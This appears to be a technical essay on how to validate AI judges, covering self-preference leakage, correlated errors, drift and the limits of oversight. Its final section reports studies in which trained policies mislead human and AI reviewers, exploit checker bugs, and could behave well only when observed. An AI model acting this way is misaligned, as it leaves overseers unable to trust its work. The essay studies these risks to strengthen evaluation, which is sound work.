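If two equally good students each win 60% of the time when their own teacher is the judge and 40% of the time under the other judge, the score is 20%.

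For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

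Leakage was smaller when the students learned from the large models' choices between answers instead of their text. Students trained this way with DPO had a score of 5.2%. Mixing in data from other sources also reduced the score, but leakage did not clearly disappear below any proportion of related data.

The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of style while keeping the meaning, which reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can therefore favor a related model's student even when it can't identify the student's teacher, and instructions to ignore authorship are unlikely to help much.

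GPT-4o and Llama had leakage scores close to zero when compared with each other. This may mean neither favors its student. But the score measures only differences between two judges, so it would also be zero if both had the same bias. A developer who used one to check the other would then see close agreement and miss the bias.

### Errors that several judges make together

Agreement among judges from different companies might seem to rule out the quirks of any one family. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because of a bias they share. Such joint mistakes were common among the judges whose verdicts on math problems Iyengar analysed. If $n$ judges' errors correlate at $c$, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging

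$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two.

Comparing unanimous verdicts with human votes can expose joint mistakes, but noise in the votes can look much the same. Suppose twelve judges all prefer the same answer, and the one person who voted on that comparison agrees with them only 60% of the time. If voters pick the better answer with probability $v$ and the judges are right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the agreement rate is

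$$va + (1-v)(1-a)$$

If voters are right 60% of the time, a 60% agreement rate between judges and voters could mean the judges are right every time. If voters are right 70% of the time, the same agreement rate means the judges are right 75% of the time, and if voters are right 90% of the time, it means the judges are right about 63% of the time.

More votes on each comparison would help distinguish these cases. With 25 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority would agree with perfect judges about 85% of the time. If the voters are each right 70% of the time and the judges 75%, agreement would be only about 74%. However, extra votes can't remove a bias that the voters share.

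### When the judge is part of the system

The overlap is greatest when a system uses the judge, or something like it, to produce the outputs under test. Many search engines, for example, first retrieve a large set of documents and then use a language model, the reranker, to put the most relevant ones at the top. When researchers evaluate the search engine, a language model may also decide which documents count as relevant.

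*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this can make a leaderboard misleading over time. Researchers first confirm that the judge agrees with people about the existing systems. Developers then find that using the judge's signal improves their systems, and many adopt it. The leaderboard now compares systems unlike the ones researchers used to validate the judge, and increasingly ranks them by how closely they match the judge. As an extreme example, BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, would get a perfect score if researchers defined the relevant documents as its top 20 results.

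Reranking can still improve quality. Suppose one system writes 16 answers and keeps the one that the first judge in the earlier example scores highest. If that judge's correlations also hold among one model's answers, quality rises by 0.53 standard deviations, but the judge's score rises by 1.77. A rival system raises quality by one standard deviation without changing length, and its score rises by only 0.30. The judge ranks the reranking system first, although the rival improved quality almost twice as much.

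Using a different judge for the evaluation may not correct the order. If the second judge has the same loadings but independent errors, its score for the reranking system still rises by 0.80, compared with 0.30 for the rival.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested for this bias on two public search datasets from 2019 and 2020. They found that language-model judges significantly favored rankers based on language models and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems. A preliminary test found no comparable bias concerning AI-generated text. They also cite a search submission, discussed by Clarke and Dietz, that was built to exploit a known automatic judge. It came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th in the manual one.

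### A translation system that came first automatically

The organizers of the 2025 WMT translation competition warned entrants about the same problem in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). The automatic ranking might favor systems that write several translations and use a metric to choose among them. Some entrants had also trained on scores from one of the judges used in the evaluation.

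For most languages, the automatic ranking combined two prompted language models with three metrics trained to imitate human ratings. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7B translation model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better, except in the last row, where 1 is best.

| | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
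| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| CometKiwi (trained) | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX (trained) | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| XCOMET (trained) | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| Combined rank score | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. In the final results, which used professional human raters, it ranked considerably below the top systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Gemini was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs.

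Both prompted judges had scored Gemini higher in these two languages, though one of them by only 0.1 points for Czech, but the three trained metrics outweighed them. The organizers note that such metrics' scores often correlate highly with one another, so the three probably added much less evidence than three independent metrics would. For Bhojpuri, where the ranking relied only on matching characters with a human translation, Gemini scored 1.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 11.5. One would expect this pattern from a system optimized for the trained metrics, although Shy-hunyuan-MT could also just be weak in Bhojpuri.

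### Checks for a shared bias

The most obvious check is to measure the suspected feature and adjust for it. With votes, a developer can add the feature to the model that turns them into a ranking:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two systems' strengths, $d$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the voters' preference for longer answers. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

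In the opening example, removing length from the outcome lowers the first judge's correlation with it from 0.45 to 0.11. This is below the judge's true correlation with quality, 0.3, because the remaining outcome is mostly noise, with a reliability of 0.14. Dividing 0.11 by the square root of 0.14 gives the correct 0.3, but a developer would need a lot of data to estimate such small numbers well.

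Adjustment removes only the effects of features that someone measured. If the judge and the voters both favor flattery, they will still agree after the developer controls for length and markdown. Adjustment can also attribute part of an answer's quality to its length, when good answers are longer because they cover more of the question. Rewriting the same content at different lengths avoids this problem if only the length changes.

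A developer can instead use an outcome that presentation can't affect, such as whether a program passes hidden tests or whether a proof checker accepts a formal proof. If test results load 0.5 on quality and 0 on length, the three judges in the first table correlate with them at 0.15, 0 and 0.30, which ranks the judges correctly. But this evidence covers only work that a program can check. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as math, and more on writing and programming. A judge validated on math problems may still have a serious bias when it grades essays.

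Outcomes of different kinds can also help, because they are less likely to share the same contaminant. If a judge and two outcomes have nothing in common except quality, the judge's correlation with quality follows from the three correlations between them:

$$\text{correlation with quality} = \sqrt{\frac{r_{x1}\,r_{x2}}{r_{12}}}$$

Here $r_{x1}$ and $r_{x2}$ are the judge's correlations with the two outcomes, and $r_{12}$ is the outcomes' correlation with each other. Suppose the second outcome is how rarely programs need repairs, with a loading of 0.4 on quality. The first judge correlates with test results at 0.15 and with the repair record at 0.12, and the two outcomes correlate at 0.20. The formula correctly gives 0.3. With votes in place of the repair record, it gives 0.67, because the judge and the voters both also favor length. The result doesn't show whether the formula's assumption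 has failed, so the developer needs a separate reason to believe that the outcomes have different faults.

A developer could test for a shared bias by entering a deliberately bad system alongside the real ones, such as a model instructed to write long, well-formatted answers that are wrong. If both the judge and the voters rank it highly, their agreement on the real systems is poor evidence of quality. A low rank doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the judge may penalize blatant errors and still score the longer of two decent answers higher. The sentinel metrics in translation research work on a similar principle.

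*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends collecting new human judgments of the current systems in every evaluation cycle to avoid circularity. Ensembles, secret prompts and judges from other model families offer less protection, because developers can build the same things into their systems. Developers can't build new human judgments into a system, but they can train a reward model on past votes and use it to choose answers, so the next voters will see more of whatever earlier voters liked. New votes would expose a system that exploits an AI judge's quirks, but they might reward one that exploits the voters' quirks.

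### Whether a shared bias is simply what users prefer

For some purposes, a judge is right to favor long, well-formatted answers if users like them too. A company that only wants to predict which answer users will choose should count length as part of the outcome, and the first judge's validity for that purpose is 0.45. Formatting can also make an answer more useful, since a numbered list may be easier to follow than a paragraph.

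The objection is weaker when users want something they can't easily see. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, then regret the choice on learning that the answer omitted a dangerous side effect. The vote records a guess about quality that the user would have corrected with more information. In July 2026, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, which lets readers see where the two rankings differ.

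A company can test which explanation applies. It could randomly give users either a long or a short version of the same content, then measure how well they complete a task with it. If the long version helps, length is part of quality for that task. If users prefer the long version but do no better with it, the company has to decide whether the pleasure is worth the extra reading time. It could also show voters an expert's list of the errors in each answer and see whether they change their votes.

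Even if users do prefer longer answers, they may not prefer the much longer ones that training on the judge can produce. The objection also doesn't apply to a bias that only AI models share. When a judge and a grader both favor the style of their own model family, the company can't learn from their agreement whether its users like that style.

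## What late, aggregate evidence says about a single verdict

Suppose an AI judge's rankings match outcomes that don't share its biases, and policies trained on its scores improve. This evidence supports a claim about the average of many thousands of verdicts. But a pharmacist who asks an AI assistant whether two drugs are safe together has to decide whether to trust the judge's approval of that particular answer.

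Applying a judge's average accuracy to a single verdict assumes that the new item resembles the items the average was computed from. If the pharmacist's question were drawn at random from those items, a judge that is right 80% of the time would have an 80% chance of being right about it. But the pharmacist knows that the question is about drug interactions, and the judge may be much worse at those.

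### Correlations between groups and between people

Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used 1930 US census data to show how far a correlation across groups can differ from the correlation across the individuals in them.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

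Immigrants were more likely than natives to be illiterate, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the natives were more literate. Some of Robinson's state data was wrong, and a later correction changed the state-level correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship between groups also holds for individuals.

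With an AI judge, the groups are usually systems and the individuals are items. Robinson's formula, rearranged, is the one that split Landesberg's overall correlation into parts between and within prompts:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{b_x b_y} + r_w\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between scores and outcomes across all items, $r_b$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation within groups. The share of variance that lies between groups is $b_x$ for the scores and $b_y$ for the outcomes. Suppose the groups are systems, and a judge's average scores correlate at 0.9 with average outcomes across them. If differences between systems make up 10% of the variance in both scores and outcomes, and the two are unrelated within each system, the correlation across all items is only 0.09.

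### How little an average rules out

In 1953, Duncan and Davis worked out what a group's total reveals about part of the group without any further assumptions. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, give their bounds as formulas. For a judge with average accuracy $A$, the accuracy $a$ on a subset that makes up a share $s$ of the items must satisfy

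$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{A - (1-s)}{s}\right) \le a \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{A}{s}\right)$$

The lower limit is reached if as many of the judge's mistakes as possible fall inside the subset, and the upper limit is reached if as few as possible do.

| Subset's share of the items | Possible accuracy if the average is 80% | Possible accuracy if the average is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
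| 20% | 0% to 100% | 95% to 100% |
| 50% | 60% to 100% | 98% to 100% |
| 90% | 78% to 89% | 99% to 100% |

If a subset's share of all items is no larger than the judge's error rate, the judge could be wrong on every item in it. A single verdict is the smallest possible subset, so the bounds can't rule out that it is wrong unless the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose an audit reports only that 8,000 of a judge's 10,000 verdicts were right. Drug interactions account for 500 of the verdicts. The judge could have been right on 400 of those, or 80%. It could also have been right on only 150 of them, or 30%, and on 7,850 of the other 9,500, or about 83%. In that second case, a pharmacist would do better to assume the opposite of each drug-interaction verdict. The total is 8,000 either way, and auditing more verdicts from the same mix would not show which case is true if the audit still reported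 only the total.

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. Jiang and colleagues assumed that a group's behavior changes linearly with its share of the local population. On datasets where the truth was known and the assumption passed a plausibility check, this cut the width of the bounds by about 45% on average, and the narrower bounds still contained the truth more than 97% of the time.

In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) used county totals to estimate Covid-19 vaccination rates by party, with an assumption about only the direction of some differences. They assumed that if Republicans were less likely than Democrats in the same county to get vaccinated, people of either party would also be less likely to get vaccinated in more Republican counties, and the reverse if Republicans were more likely. They estimated that the rate was between 61% and 81% for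 Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans.

A developer might similarly assume that the judge does no better on drug interactions than elsewhere. This assumption lowers the upper limit from 100% to 80% but doesn't raise the lower limit, which is the one that matters to the pharmacist.

### Breaking the outcomes down

The most direct remedy is to record outcomes separately by topic and difficulty. The developer then only has to assume that a new item resembles others in its category. That assumption can still fail if the categories are too broad. If half of the health questions concern drug interactions, the judge in the example would be right on 56% of health questions overall, but its accuracy would not be 56% on either half.

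Accuracy estimates for narrow categories are noisy because each category contains few items. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate in every category, and a developer divides 10,000 verdicts evenly among 100 categories. Each category's measured accuracy would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the lowest would typically be about 70%. The developer should therefore check a suspicious category on new data before concluding that the judge is bad at it.

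### Varying what the judge decides

A company can also learn from differences in how many cases the judge handles. Suppose its offices let the judge decide a share $X$ of cases and leave the rest to staff. Each office's success rate is then

$$Y = X B_{\text{judge}} + (1 - X) B_{\text{staff}}$$

where each $B$ is the success rate of the cases decided that way. If offices where the judge decides 40% of cases succeed 78% of the time, and those where it decides 60% succeed 76% of the time, a straight line through these points gives 72% for the judge's cases and 82% for the staff's.

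This method, called ecological regression, works if neither success rate depends on how many cases the judge decides or on the size of the office. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, compare this condition to random assignment in an experiment. Their example of the condition failing is the 1968 US presidential election. In North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave more of their votes to George Wallace, the segregationist candidate. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for Wallace. The extra support came from white voters in those counties.

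An office with excellent staff might also be the quickest to hand cases to the judge, and anyone reading the line would then credit the judge with the staff's work. Adjusting for known differences between offices helps only if those differences include the ones that matter. When Kuriwaki and McCartan knew the true answers, all the methods they tested tended to overestimate racial polarization in voting.

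Unlike election researchers, a company can assign the shares at random. It can also switch the judge on and off for drug questions alone and see how the total changes. But drug questions are only 5% of cases, so the company has to multiply that change by 20 to get the effect on them. This also multiplies any error, so an error of one point in the total becomes an error of 20 points.

### Learning about items from group totals

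Some advertising systems protect privacy by reporting how many people in a group bought something, without identifying the buyers. Learning from label proportions is a set of machine learning methods for such data. These methods train a model to label each item so that the labels in each group add up to the group's known total. A developer could train such a model on group outcomes, then compare its labels with the judge's verdicts.

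Matching the totals doesn't guarantee correct labels. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Learning from Label Proportions* that if every group is half good and half bad, a model can match every total and mislabel every item. Relying on totals is safer when groups are nearly uniform. If 95% of the items in each group have the same label, a model that matches the totals exactly must label at least 90% of items correctly.

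It also works better if someone forms the groups at random. The correlation between group averages then equals the correlation between individual items, apart from sampling error, so the ecological fallacy disappears. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, show how to estimate a model's average error on items from such groups. For a judge that passes or fails items, their formula reduces to

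$$\text{error} = v(1-p) + (1-v)p - k(\alpha - p)(2v - 1)$$

averaged over groups of $k$ items. Here $v$ is the share of the group that the judge passed, $\alpha$ is the share that turned out well and $p$ is the share that turns out well overall. The last term lowers the estimated error when the groups that the judge passed more often also turned out better.

Learning from groups of $k$ takes about $k$ times as many examples as learning from individual labels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, tested methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their own method did best on average, but with random groups its accuracy fell from 94% for groups of 16 to 67% for groups of 128.

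Most methods assume that items are grouped at random, but real groups often form by region or customer type. Ma and colleagues instead assume that an item's label depends only on the item, not on its group. In a test on blood cells grouped by patient, their method and a rival both classified about 94% of cells correctly. When all 13 cell types were weighted equally, however rare, their method's accuracy was 71% and the rival's was 57%. Using a model to fill in missing labels can therefore leave a weak subset undetected, just as averaging can.

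### Score margins and a small labeled sample

A developer can check whether larger differences in the judge's scores go with larger gains in the outcome. If they do, a verdict with a wide margin deserves more trust than one with a narrow margin, provided a margin means the same thing for the new item as for the old ones. This assumption fails if, for example, the judge is confidently wrong about drug interactions. In the preregistered trial on web pages, even the judge's unanimous votes predicted the winners no better than chance.

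When experts can label some items, a small labeled sample often reveals more than a large aggregate. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a judge at Meta that decides whether a post matches a request such as "more NBA news". Raters who couldn't see the judge's verdicts labeled 296 pairs of requests and posts. They agreed with the judge on 94.4% of the posts it had called relevant (interval 88.8% to 98.9%). Settling the labels took some effort, because all three initial ratings matched for only 118 of the 300 pairs originally sampled.

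That result applies to a new post if the post comes from the same kind of traffic as the sample. A developer who suspects a weak spot, such as drug questions, should sample from it directly. On 20 labeled drug questions, a judge with 80% accuracy would get about 16 right and one with 30% accuracy about 6, so the developer is unlikely to confuse the two. A random sample of all questions would need about 400 labels to include 20 on drugs.

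If nobody suspects a weak spot, the developer can look for patterns among the errors in a random sample. In the earlier example, about 60 of 300 randomly chosen verdicts would be wrong. Drug interactions make up only a twentieth of the questions but would account for 10 or 11 of those errors, which is over a sixth.

### When the judge has changed since

If outcomes take six months to arrive, they are evidence about the judge as it was six months ago. Wang and colleagues argue that validation applies to the whole measuring instrument, which they define as the model and its version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which control how the model generates text) and threshold. They followed this rule in their own work. The audit tested the judge's "relevant" category, but another experiment counted posts that the same judge scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Because the audit hadn't tested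 that threshold, they called the result "judge-qualified yield".

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows that a small update to a judge can change most of its top selections. It replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the proposals, prompt and threshold the same. The update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, compared with about 70% if a new top 30% had been chosen at random. The new version gave one identical score to 93% of the proposals, so most of its top 30% must have been tied with proposals it left out.

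An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) therefore counts regressions, which are items that an older version of a search judge labeled correctly and a newer one gets wrong. It warns that a prompt validated on one version may not work as well on the next. *PromptOps* (2026) notes a similar risk in editing the prompt, since a revision that corrects known failures can worsen verdicts on cases the judge previously handled well.

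The judge's accuracy can fall without any change in the judge. *PromptOps* calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in the cases it judges. If drug interactions grew from 5% to 20% of questions, the average accuracy of the judge in the example would fall from 80% to 72%, although it would be no worse at questions about drug interactions or at other questions.

A developer can estimate how much of the old evidence still applies by keeping the old items and scoring them again with the new judge. Suppose the old judge was right on 80% of its pass-or-fail verdicts, and the new one reverses 10% of them. Exactly one judge is right about each reversed verdict, so the new accuracy on those items is

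$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + d\,(1 - 2w)$$

where $d$ is the share of verdicts reversed and $w$ is the share of those on which the old judge was right. Without any labels, the new accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Labeling 100 of the reversed verdicts would estimate the change in accuracy with a standard error of about 1 point. Labeling 100 random items to measure the new accuracy from scratch would give a standard error of about 4 points.

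When the evidence is a correlation, the earlier formula relating the judge, the experts and the eventual outcome also applies to an old judge, a new judge and an outcome. For example, an old judge's scores might correlate at 0.8 with the outcome. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.95 on the same systems, the new judge's correlation with the outcome is between 0.57 and 0.95. If they correlate at only 0.7, the range is 0.13 to 0.99, and the old result is almost no help.

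Other changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| What changed | What the old evidence still supports | What needs a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | How the judge orders items | How often its accepted and rejected items are right |
| The mix of questions | Accuracy on each kind of question, if the items within each kind are similar | The overall average, recalculated for the new mix |
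| The policies judged | Verdicts on the old policies' outputs | A sample of the new policies' outputs |

These changes can also happen together. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a system or its judge has changed. To simulate changes in the judge alone, it rescored the same answers with a smaller model and, separately, with a stricter prompt. A developer can likewise score a fixed set of answers every month, since any consistent shift in those scores must come from the judge.

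### Whether to check label by label

Researchers disagree about whether good averages are enough to validate a judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should compare the judge with people on individual labels, which for a search engine means each query-document pair. It cites a study of chatbots in which system-level Spearman correlation was a perfect 1, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. It also recommends repeating the comparison as judges and systems change.

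On the other view, if a developer uses a judge only for averages, only the averages need to be valid. Dietz and colleagues give the example of the design company Canva, which tests changes to its search engine on documents and queries written by a language model, then runs live experiments with users. Canva sees no need for human labels in the early tests as long as the improvements they show point in the same direction as the live results. This is safer in Canva's case because each query has exactly one right answer and the search engine contained no language model.

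The case for averages is strongest for ranking models. By the averaging formula, a judge that often disagrees with labels on single items can still rank models correctly if its errors don't favor any of them. Ranking therefore shouldn't require high overall agreement with labels, though labels can reveal whether the judge favors one model.

An average may also no longer hold after the systems change. Dietz and colleagues compared rankings of 60 search systems by human labels and by an AI judge called Umbrela. The two rankings disagreed on the order of about 8% of pairs of systems. After the researchers used Umbrela to reorder every system's results, the disagreement rose to 18%, an increase that could not have been predicted from the earlier system-level agreement.

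Suppose a judge filters 100,000 training examples, 70% of which are good, and it is right about 80% of both the good and the bad ones. It keeps 56,000 good examples and 6,000 bad ones, which raises the share of good examples to 90%. Now suppose 5,000 of the examples are about drug interactions, and 70% of those are good too. If the judge's accuracy is 30% on both the good and the bad drug examples and 83% elsewhere, the overall numbers are nearly the same. But it keeps 1,050 good and 1,050 bad drug examples, so the bad share among them rises from 30% to 50%.

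The average correctly shows that filtering improves the data as a whole, but the model trained on that data may get worse at answering questions about drugs. A developer could detect this without labeling all the data, by measuring the trained model on each topic or labeling a few retained examples from each topic.

A developer who uses a judge to block harmful answers needs to know how many it misses, and average accuracy is nearly useless for this. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that never blocks anything is right 99.9% of the time. Even agreement with labels on a random sample is weak evidence, because the sample will contain few harmful answers or none.

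Showing that a judge rarely errs takes many labels. In Meta's audit, raters found no clearly irrelevant posts among those the judge had called relevant, but they checked only about 90 such posts, so the true share of clearly irrelevant ones could still be as high as 4%. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1% of harmful answers, a developer would need to test it on about 300 harmful answers and find no misses. Finding that many in ordinary traffic would mean labeling about 300,000 answers. Writing harmful answers for the test takes less work, but the developer must then assume that real ones will resemble them.

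Even with a miss rate below 1%, the judge could miss nearly all harmful answers of a rare kind, because the rate is an average over all harmful answers. If one wrong answer about a drug could kill someone, the company needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the judge, such as checking every answer against a database of known drug interactions.

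## Whether the test still works when policies surpass their reviewers

Labeling even a small sample of verdicts requires people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When a policy becomes better at some kind of work than anyone available to review it, a company may have no one who can do this. Outcomes seem to avoid the problem, because people can often recognize a good result without being able to judge the work behind it. For example, someone who can't read code can see that a program runs, and anyone can check whether a forecast came true.

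### Proofs that a computer checked

Some recent mathematical results are correct even though few people, if any, fully understand them. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and the paper's web page labels human understanding as "some parts". But the proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so mathematicians can know the result is right before they understand why.

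If an AI judge had scored the proof beforehand, Lean's acceptance of the proof could have been used to test the judge. But a formal proof can expose only one kind of mistake, which is rejecting a correct argument. If nobody manages to write a formal proof, the argument may be false or just hard to formalize, so a developer also needs proofs in which someone has found an error to measure how often a judge approves bad ones.

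People still have to understand what the program accepted. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the same hypothesis, and in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement without judging the proof. The statement correctly expressed the intended result, though for a weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store. Lean's acceptance would therefore be strong evidence that a judge was right to call the theorem true, but it couldn't be used to check whether a judge was right to call the algorithm useful.

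A theorem's statement can be far shorter than its proof. In August 2026, Claude took about eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The proof is 13 million lines long, while the theorem's statement fits on one line. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps. But the checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, now fixed, that let an invalid proof pass. Training a policy to satisfy a checker could reward it for finding such bugs.

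### What it takes to recognize an outcome

| Outcome | What people must understand | When it arrives | How a policy could influence the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker accepts a formal proof | The theorem's statement | Minutes to hours after someone formalizes the proof | Exploiting a bug in the checker |
| A program passes hidden tests | What the program should do | Seconds to hours | Writing faulty code that passes predictable tests |
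| A forecast comes true | The question | Days to years | Changing the event, if people act on the forecast |
| A drug lowers the death rate in a trial | How to run a fair trial | Years | Hardly at all, if outsiders run the trial |
| Reviewers approve the work | The work itself | Minutes to weeks | Being persuasive |
| No serious accident happens | What would count as an accident | Never with certainty | Behaving well only under observation |

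Some work has no outcome that would settle whether it was right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task fully verifiable if the question alone determines the right answer, and ideally verifiable if the answer becomes definite once some missing information is available. A forecast is ideally verifiable, since the missing information is what happens later. In unverifiable tasks, disagreement remains no matter what anyone learns. Research strategy is partly unverifiable, because researchers' disagreements about proposals can come from different values as well as different expectations.

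### Approval won by persuasion

Reviewers' approval is probably the easiest of these outcomes for a policy to influence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much approval and correctness can differ, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

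The policies were 7B models trained with PPO. A reward model based on either Chatbot Arena votes or people's ratings of similar arguments scored the answers to questions. Programs were rewarded for passing the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

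| Task and training signal | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. A company that tested these training signals by asking people whether the new outputs were right would have concluded that all three worked.

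The evaluators tried just as hard after the policies were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy improved, and its mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem. The models were small by current standards, and reviewers with more time would probably catch more errors. The training signal for programming also imitated the evaluators' habits, which made their tests easier to pass. But the Arena votes came from other people doing other tasks, and training on them had a similar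 effect.

AI reviewers have the same weakness. In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained policies that earned high scores from an AI grader by writing text that misled it. A policy may get past a reviewer even without such training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

### Why a weaker judge can't stretch scarce labels far

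Suppose a company can afford trustworthy outcomes for only 100 of a policy's answers. It could add an AI judge's verdicts on 100,000 more and use prediction-powered inference to correct the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) that if the judge is right no more often than the policy, no unbiased method can estimate the policy's accuracy more precisely than 200 trustworthy outcomes would on their own.

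Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts, the best possible method multiplies the value of the labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed ½ for such a judge. Counting mistakes helps explain why. If a policy gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the judge must make at least 100 mistakes of its own. If it catches 80 of the wrong answers, it makes only 20 mistakes by passing the rest, so it must make at least 80 more by failing right answers. However many wrong answers it catches, at least half of the answers it fails are right.

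Write $a$ for the share of answers that are wrong and $f$ for the share the judge fails. Let $v$ be the share of failed answers that really are wrong, and $h$ the share of wrong answers that the judge fails. Then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{v - a}{1 - a} \times \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

If verdicts and truth are positively correlated, the second fraction is at most 1 and the first is at most $v$, which is at most ½. The gain can be much smaller than the limit. A judge that rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 100 of the 900 right ones is correct 88% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only 0.29, so it makes 100 labels worth at most 141.

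Without labels, a judge that is less accurate than the policies it scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a policy's answer correct when it matches its own. Policy A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and policy B gets those 70 plus 20 more. On the 30 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so A scores 90 and B scores 80, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when each question has two possible answers and each policy gets right everything the judge does.

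The factor-of-two limit assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample, that the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, and that they do so no more often than the policy is right. The last assumption is natural only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible gain usually stayed below two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the gain slightly, but not above two when the judge was the weaker model.

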